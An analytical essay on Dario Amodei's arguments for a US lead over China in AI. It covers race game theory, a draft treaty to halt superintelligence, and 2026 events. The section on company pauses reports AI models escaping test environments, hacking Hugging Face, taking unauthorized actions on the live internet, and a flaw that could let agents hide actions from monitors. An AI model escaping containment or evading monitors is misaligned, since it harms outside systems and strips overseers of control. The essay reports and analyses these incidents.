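Even if the United States avoided war, it could lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman reason that one state is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage unless AI improves extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. But very fast improvement also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling AI. Amodei hopes the United States could secure a durable lead by using AI systems to build smarter ones, which is therefore also one of the most dangerous ways to develop AI.

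Even an AI that stayed under control would give the few people who commanded it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, and could make a coup far easier.

Since racing is so dangerous even for the winner, Katzke and Futerman think that each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the example they use, the payoffs to one state are these:

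| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That would make cooperation fairly easy, since even unreliable checks could give it that much confidence.

However, the result depends heavily on the zero for being at an adversary's mercy. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments regard this as a worst-case outcome, yet in the table it is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If it were worth −100, a state should hold back only if it was about 93% sure that its rival would too. Katzke and Futerman could fairly respond that the value of 1 for a mutual race is also too high, since such a race might end in war or extinction. If a mutual race were worth −90, the required confidence would drop to about 56%,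 so imperfect checks might be enough for governments that fear a race almost as much as they fear losing one. Amodei might also object to the 2 for racing while the rival holds back. If a world led by democracies is better than one in which both sides hold back, the United States should race whatever China does.

Amodei's argument also doesn't depend on AI giving either country a decisive military advantage. China could become stronger without being able to disarm the United States, and could use AI to repress its own citizens without threatening anyone else's nuclear weapons. War seems less likely than *The Manhattan Trap* implies. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They would worry more if one side's AI systems were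 visibly improving themselves at great speed, or if there were a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence. If he is right, each country has less reason to attack its rival's project, but also less reason to rush its own.

### Is an American lead safe?

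Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup raises the broader objection that Amodei treats American power as benign. After the DeepSeek essay, a writer at 404 Media said in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* that he would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if he had to, but that these weren't the only choices. A harsher critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, complained that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The critic said Amodei then works to give a terrible power to "the world's most lethal military machine" under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another.

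The objection is a fair criticism of the January 2025 essay. Amodei mentions the Chinese government's human rights violations and aggressive conduct abroad, and warns that the government would be less restrained if it matched the United States in AI. He also describes the United States and its allies taking "a commanding and long-lasting lead", but he doesn't ask what might restrain them. His only qualification is in a footnote, where he says that the aim is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits.

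It is less fair to the June 2026 essay, where Amodei warns that governments could use a fully automated drone army to carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. He suggests that courts or legal panels should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that nobody should use them against Americans at home. He would stop the government from buying bulk data on its citizens, and would give anyone facing government action the right to AI as capable as the government's own. He doesn't trust companies with this power either.

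These proposals follow from his reason for fearing autocratic AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse to obey. A government that could do without them might be impossible to overthrow. This is a serious reason to want democracies to stay ahead, even if China never threatens another country. Rendall and colleagues agree that it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but they point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

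In a democracy, courts, legislators and voters can demand safeguards against this, which is a real advantage over China. But the safeguards have to exist before the government acquires the power they are meant to limit. Amodei offered his safeguards as ideas for lawmakers to consider, and he didn't say whether the United States should still try to extend its lead if Congress ignored them. Coalition members would have to adopt similar safeguards, but it is hard to see how the other members could expel the United States for failing to do so, because they would depend on it so heavily for AI and defence.

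### What is China trying to do?

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing would be rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider losing control and Chinese domination equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it. If the chance that China would build it were 5%, that government would not. So the case for racing depends partly on what China intends.

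Amodei told ChinaTalk that by default the US and China would "race to build" AI "as fast as they can". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes that China is racing. In 2018 he and Cave warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people may believe it. Others, in Rendall and colleagues' view, may be exaggerating deliberately, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from policies meant to beat China.

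China's official plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The goal was ambitious but made no reference to superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Rendall and colleagues also see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek published the weights of its best model, which are the numbers needed to run it. A government that thought its companies were close to a decisive weapon probably wouldn't let them give it away.

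American officials have been more explicit about racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world.

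Some evidence also supports Amodei, most of it about Chinese companies. He estimated that DeepSeek's reported stock of chips had cost about $1 billion, and that major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the contrary evidence in a footnote, citing an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Amodei had also heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation wanted to discuss AI safety, though he wasn't there. The Chinese government could also have plans that it hasn't announced.

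Chinese companies are competing to build very capable models, and some of their leaders want superintelligence, but the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to get it first is thin. Amodei can accept this and still worry, because the bipolar world he describes would come about if China just followed the United States and obtained enough chips. The Communist Party could also use AI for repression without ever wanting to be first, and governments can change their aims faster than they can build chip factories. It is therefore sensible to be cautious about selling chips to China even if it isn't racing today.

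But if China is following, the United States has less reason to hurry. A follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, as DeepSeek showed with reasoning models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too, though they could still narrow the gap. If American companies speed up, they give Chinese companies more to copy and Beijing more reason to join the race in earnest. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to join if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese officials can read Amodei's essays too, and Katzke and Futerman think that phrases like "eternal 1991" give them a clear reason to worry about their security.

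## Is slowing AI as infeasible as Amodei said in January 2026?

Chip controls might hold China back, but they don't slow the leading countries. In January 2026, near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argues that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going" because AI is worth too much to them in money and military power, and he sees no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" that could hold them to a promise. He allows only for "a slight moderation", which would use up some of the lead over China.

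Amodei claims both that China would not want to stop and that, if it did agree to stop, nobody could make sure that it had. A government that would gladly slow down alongside its rival may still race because it can't check what the rival is doing. For that government, the only obstacle is enforcement, which engineers and diplomats can work on.

Earlier in the same essay, Amodei is less absolute. He thinks there is "a decent chance" that much more significant action will eventually be warranted, if people find stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger that is specific enough to write rules around. Until then, he recommends limited rules. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, since drastic action could be both justified and impossible. But waiting for better evidence would have little point if no evidence could make a slowdown possible, so "fundamentally" is probably too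 strong a word for what he believes.

### How the danger changes the incentives

Whether two governments would race in spite of the danger depends on how great they think the danger is. A simple game shows this. The payoffs are invented, catastrophe is worth 0 to both countries, and q is the chance of catastrophe if just one of them races. The table gives the payoff to one country:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
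|---|---|---|
| Country slows | 76 | 20(1 − q) |
| Country races | 100(1 − q) | 30 |

Suppose both governments put q at 10%. If its rival slows, a country can expect 90 by racing and 76 by slowing too. If its rival races, it can expect 30 by racing and 18 by slowing. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and expect 30, when they could each have expected 76 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation Amodei describes.

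Now suppose both governments put q at 30%. If a country expects its rival to slow down, it should slow down too, because racing alone is worth 70 and slowing together is worth 76. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because racing is then worth 30 and slowing down is worth 14. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman called a trust dilemma. Slowing down becomes the better response to a rival that slows down once q rises above 24%, the point where 100(1 − q) = 76.

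The value of AI, the selfishness of the governments and the quality of the inspectors are the same in both versions. Only the perceived danger differs. But both governments have to perceive that danger to avoid a race. If Washington put q at 30% and Beijing put it at 10%, Beijing would race, and Washington, expecting that, would race too. Amodei's argument therefore holds unless both governments think racing is dangerous enough and each can find out what the other is doing.

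Verification matters in both versions of the game, for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma each country would like to cheat, so inspectors have to make cheating unprofitable. If a country caught cheating loses its head start because the other begins racing too, both end up with 30. With a chance d of being caught, cheating at q = 10% is worth 90 − 60d, which is less than 76 once d is above about 23%. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter them, but they would have to detect the rest early enough for the honest country to catch up.

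In the assurance game, no country wants to race if its rival slows down, but each is afraid of slowing down alone. At q = 30%, a country should slow down only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will. At q = 50% it needs to be only 43% sure, so the more dangerous a race looks, the weaker the checks can be. (The example holds the value of a mutual race at 30. In reality, greater danger would reduce that value too, so a country would need even less confidence.) A government in an assurance game also has a reason to let inspectors into its own data centres, because it gains by proving that it has slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would want inspectors only in its rival's.

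### What an agreement could look like

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted an enforcement mechanism of the kind Amodei said was lacking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) proposes a halt, possibly for decades, rather than a slowdown. They don't expect governments to adopt it immediately.

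The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its governing council, and other countries would join. It would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴, and a developer using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller training runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit of 10²⁴ is low. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek used about four times that many operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

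To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside the facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking, allowing fewer inspections and more use of the chips.

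The members would start with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment against countries that refused to join. Amodei already supports these controls and believes they mostly work, so he accepts part of the mechanism. Verification requires more of governments. To deny China chips, the United States needs the help of a few friendly countries where companies make them. To verify an agreement, the United States and China would have to admit each other's inspectors.

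Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft also has drawbacks. People would go without useful AI that developers could otherwise have built. Industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to AI safety. A government could abuse the power to centralize computing and track researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an unrestrained race is worse in this respect, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. The United States would also give up its technological lead, which would probably trouble Amodei most.

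They think the risk justifies all this, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to move governments. They note that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. With the invented payoffs above, a selfish government would still race at 10%, but would narrowly prefer a mutual slowdown at 25%. The switch falls within his range by coincidence, and he was estimating the overall danger, not the danger when one country races alone. But 10% can be enough if governments count extinction as far worse than losing to a rival, as in the revised version of Grace's game. If catastrophe is valued at −300 instead of 0, and the values of mutual slowing and mutual racing stay the same, the switch would come at 6%.

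### Could anyone enforce it?

Better algorithms are harder to track than chips, which are large, expensive and traceable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train today, a thousand times the limit. At that rate, the same model would fit under the limit after about 6.3 years, and under 10²², where nobody is monitoring, after about 10.5 years. A halt meant to last for decades would therefore fail long before it was due to end.

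So the draft also has to stop people from discovering better algorithms. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. That seems optimistic, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from permitted research in the same field, often by the same people, and a single discovery could equal years of ordinary progress. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of progress.

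Secret projects are a second worry. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they insist on finding existing chips instead of relying on owners to report them. They believe no state runs a large secret AI facility yet, but that this could change as governments realize what superintelligence would mean for their power. They concede that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting the risk that somebody is secretly building superintelligence and taking the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves.

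The hardest case is a leading member that openly breaks the agreement. The draft's penalties begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. These might work against a small country, but against the United States or China they amount to little more than a threat that the other will start racing again, unless somebody is willing to risk war between nuclear powers. As in the prisoner's dilemma, that threat deters only if the other country has time to catch up. Since the draft leaves existing chips in place, a government that left the agreement could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues recognize this. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the AI they use today.

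A slowdown might be easier to accept than a halt. The two governments could use the same inspectors and chip records, set the limit somewhat above the current frontier and raise it each year. They would give up much less than under a halt. But large legal training runs would continue, and they could make illegal ones harder to detect.

The draft agreement answers part of Amodei's objection. Enforcement was missing in January 2026 because governments had not built it, and some of what they would need, such as chip tracking, is within reach. But the draft doesn't show that enforcement would last for decades, or that it could restrain the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues think neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement.

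Chips may also become harder to trace. They are traceable now because so few companies can make them, and that is changing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, sees few Chinese orders even for the chips that China may still buy, because China is trying to develop its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it succeeds, though, inspectors will have to follow a second supply chain, in the country that American inspectors would most want to check. Export controls probably give China more reason to build its own supply chain.

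### The companies that paused

Amodei based his January judgment about slowing AI on what "the last few years" had shown. Several events later in 2026 tested that judgment, because a reader of his essay would not have expected them.

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.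 Fortune (2026) pointed out that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Reuters reported that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. OODA Loop, a security news site summarizing an Axios report, said Anthropic also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic was not bound by a promise to pause, because in February it had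 dropped its pledge to do so if its safeguards fell short.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

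These pauses are evidence that competition does not make every halt impossible. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in about three months, despite the expense and while it had strong rivals. Anthropic's pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's first one, so two of the leading developers were briefly holding back at the same time without an agreement to do so.

The pauses are weaker evidence that companies could slow down for long. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, although its largest run was on hold for longer, and each affected only part of the company's work. Both companies stopped to make repairs after losing control of their own models, not to give the world more time, and then started again. A company that is months ahead can pause for two weeks and keep its lead even if nobody joins it, but it could lose that lead during a two-year pause.

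They also show how little outsiders can check. The public learned of Anthropic's pause from Anthropic, and only after most of the training had resumed. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. If independent reviewers with access to a cooperative company can't yet confirm a repair, a foreign government would find it much harder to confirm that a company had stopped training.

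The pauses fit Amodei's view that strong action needs evidence of concrete danger. People had warned for years that AI systems might escape their developers' control, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paused like this until its own models did something of the sort. This should encourage anyone who thinks governments will act when the danger becomes obvious. But the restraint came after the incidents, which is acceptable only as long as people can recover from such incidents. By the autumn, Anthropic was asking for more than repairs, and in its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents it declared its support for "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing" frontier development, in line with Amodei's September essay. That is hard to reconcile with the view that substantial slowing is untenable, unless the pacing is meant to be very slight.

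### The government that switched off a model

The American government showed in June that it could withdraw a frontier model in an evening. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by anyone who was not an American national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government used export controls, the kind of law Amodei wanted it to use against China, and cited national security without giving details of its concern.

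Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin to restore access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Five months after Amodei described AI as almost too valuable to restrain, American officials sent Anthropic a letter restricting its best products, and the company complied within hours. So the United States, where most leading AI developers are based, has the legal power to act quickly against a developer, and its officials will use that power when they see a threat they care about.

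But the threat they had in mind was foreigners using the models. The order did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, although a long ban on foreign employees using the company's best AI would probably have slowed its research. It also applied to only two models from one company. A government that wanted to win a race might use the same power to keep its best technology at home. The episode therefore shows that the United States could enforce a limit on its own developers, as its half of any agreement with China would require, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the United States wants such a limit.

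By August, some members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for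 AI, and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

In mid-November, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face.

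Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

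None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI, but it resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues proposed, in which governments share information and build confidence before they accept any limits. If the two governments use the channel to warn each other honestly about models that escape control, their estimates of the danger could also move closer together, and the outcome of the two-country example depends entirely on those estimates. But the two governments may never get past this first stage. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

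McGuire's point supports Amodei's plan to widen the American lead first and negotiate afterwards. But the controls that widen the lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A Chinese official may conclude that a country that talks about safety while tightening chip restrictions is trying to win, and may therefore be less confident that the United States would slow down if China did. In an assurance game, a country without that confidence should race.

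American leaders have given Chinese officials little reason for confidence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, around the time of Xi's visit, Trump said the United States would not put on the brakes. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition for supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On speed, the US government's position in late 2026 was close to the one Amodei had described in January, although Amodei was now asking developers to slow down.

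Amodei's prediction that China would continue if democracies stopped is untested, because no democracy has stopped. Nothing the US and Chinese governments have published about their talks suggests that the US asked China to limit AI development, or that China refused. The clearest public refusal to slow down in 2026 came from the US president, whose country leads in AI.

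## Do the essays make racing more acceptable?

If officials and engineers believe the prediction that nobody can slow AI down, few of them will try, and the prediction will seem right without having been tested. Critics of *The Adolescence of Technology* worry about this. They also think Amodei puts the burden of proof on people who want restraint, makes strong measures sound disreputable, and gives anyone who already wants to go fast a responsible-sounding reason to do it. These effects are all plausible, but it is much harder to show that any of them has happened.

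### Can a belief in racing fulfil itself?

Amodei applies his warning about self-fulfilling beliefs only to people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he could see the logic, since people who are sure that nothing will help tend to do nothing. But he said that neither he nor his colleagues believe doom is inevitable, and that if he did, he would "just be relaxing". He puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 75%, and most of his optimism comes from the thought that people might decide not to build it.

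Stewart also remarked that alignment is a technical problem, and that believing it is solved doesn't solve it. Developers' beliefs affect whether an AI system does what they intend only through the work they put into building it. But whether two governments race depends directly on what each expects the other to do. So the belief that a race is inevitable is more likely to be self-fulfilling than the belief in doom, if either is.

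The invented two-country game from the discussion of a slowdown shows how this might happen. If there is a 30% chance of catastrophe when one country races alone, a government should slow down only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 75% sure, but then a respected insider says the rival would "simply keep going", and the government's confidence drops to 70%. It races, the rival races in response, and the insider appears to have been right. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, the insider's statement would have made no difference, because both countries would have raced anyway.

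But Amodei also tells governments that AI is very dangerous, which pushes them toward slowing down. If he persuaded both of them that the chance of catastrophe was 50%, each would need to be only 43% sure that the other would slow down. Their confidence could fall from 75% to 60% and they would still slow down. An essay that warns of disaster and also calls a slowdown untenable could therefore make a race more or less likely, depending on which message influences its readers more.

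In a 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, so they separated the risks of this rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They didn't try to measure the rhetoric's effects.

The "missile gap" is a historical example of the same worry. In the late 1950s American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was moving far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. By autumn 1961, American intelligence had learned that the Soviets had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up. The Soviets had other reasons to build missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962, but the contest that American politicians had greatly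 exaggerated in 1960 had become real.

### Who has to prove what?

Stewart's sharpest criticism is that Amodei has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic described several scenarios for how hard AI safety might be. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control AI that is more capable than they are, so nobody should build it. Stewart, in a passage that Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reproduces, quotes the company's old rule. Because signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic should always act as if it might be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In January 2026, however, Amodei made much stronger action depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

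The 2023 rule applies to Anthropic's own conduct, while Amodei's 2026 condition mainly concerns what governments should force on everyone. He argues that government action needs more care because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and might be right. Someone could, without contradiction, be very cautious with their own company and still want better evidence before restricting other companies.

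It also helps to separate two things Amodei asks for. A precaution is worth its cost if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the precaution would remove, L is the loss and c is the cost of the precaution. Suppose p is 15%, which is within Amodei's own range of 10–25%. Let the loss be 1,000 units and the cost 10. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 15 units, so governments should adopt it. A badly aimed rule that removes only a fiftieth is worth 3, so they should not.

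When Amodei asks for stronger evidence of danger, he is asking about p, and his own estimate of p already seems high enough to justify a lot. When he asks for enough detail about the danger to write rules that address it, he is asking about r, and his argument is stronger, because lawmakers who don't know how a model would go wrong may well regulate the wrong thing. This objection is weaker against a halt in training, which doesn't depend on knowing how the model would fail. To oppose a halt, Amodei would have to argue that its downsides are too great rather than that the evidence is too weak.

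Shakeel Hashim argues in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that even good evidence may arrive too late. Amodei wanted to start with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, then use the disclosures to write stricter rules. California passed a fairly light law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. But Amodei thought powerful AI could be one or two years away. Hashim asks why anyone should expect legislators to pass much tougher rules in less than a year if the easy ones took three, and calls the plan a "negligently risky bet".

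Hashim's objection is hard to answer if powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei expects. It is weaker if powerful AI is ten years away, but then there is also less need to race. Amodei himself did not wait long, and was asking for compulsory testing by June.

### Which views sound respectable?

At the start of the January essay, Amodei advises readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI in a "quasi-religious way". He complains that some people, whom he doesn't name, caused a political backlash by using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme actions without enough evidence.

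Mowshowitz sees this as an attempt to narrow what people may reasonably propose. He calls "doomerism" a slur and thinks Amodei presents himself as the sensible middle between two extremes, even though the arguments on the two sides aren't equally good. He recommends a longer criticism of these labels by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He also agrees with Greenblatt that Amodei doesn't address the actual arguments for a very high risk, that "autonomy risks" is too mild a name for AI taking over, and that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability. Mowshowitz thinks a data centre full of geniuses would quickly build something smarter than itself, and that this would matter more than anything the original geniuses did.

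Shapira similarly complains that Amodei is moving the Overton window (the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme) in the wrong direction. Legislators rely on people like Amodei to tell them which fears to take seriously, so when he says that talk of doom puts people off, he may be adding to the effect he describes. Stewart agrees, and says that anyone worried about a backlash against safety advocates shouldn't contribute to it by mocking them.

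Amodei has a point about tactics, though, since a movement can lose support by asking for too much too early. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on powerful economic interests, but he also thinks that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was a mistake and that some proposed laws would have covered models that were too small.

At least some readers noticed the middle position. Mowshowitz links to a social media summary of the essay that had 3 million views and portrayed Amodei as the reasonable one between two extremes. Semafor also reported that he warned against both doomerism and dismissing the risks. These examples suggest how people understood the essay, but not whether anyone became less willing to support a slowdown after reading it.

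The options Amodei leaves out could matter as much as the ones he dismisses. A government can prepare to slow AI down without deciding to do so, for example by recording who owns the chips and training inspectors. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today could still support these preparations as insurance. Mowshowitz points out that the January essay doesn't discuss building any such capacity. He suspects Amodei felt he couldn't be seen talking about it, so Mowshowitz doesn't treat the omission as strong evidence of what Amodei believes. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei found the subject too awkward to raise even though he fears catastrophe, and his silence would have made it slightly more awkward for others to raise.

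Mowshowitz says he broadly agrees with Greenblatt about Amodei's commitment to racing, as well as with Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress. Mowshowitz supports export controls, so his disagreement with Amodei here is about whether a country that holds its rival back should also keep racing.

Hashim identifies another way an essay can limit the options. He notices that Amodei moves between saying that disclosure laws are the wisest place to start and saying that they are all politics will allow. In Transformer's words, this lets Amodei "avoid the harder question of what should" happen. A legislator may take Amodei's claim that substantial slowing is untenable as expert advice about AI. But if he partly means that legislators won't vote for it, he is also predicting her vote, and she can vote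 differently.

Claims about competition don't have to discourage restraint. Clark reproduces a joint statement, associated with the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it. The statement says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Critics see the claim about pressure as an excuse for racing, but the statement uses it to support acting together. The effect of the claim depends on whether the writer also asks how everyone could stop at once.

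### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The clearest case of the competition argument affecting a decision comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, four weeks after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, and it dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

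Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also argued that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation. It said that a single company would find some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting its models from the most capable foreign spies, very hard to achieve without help.

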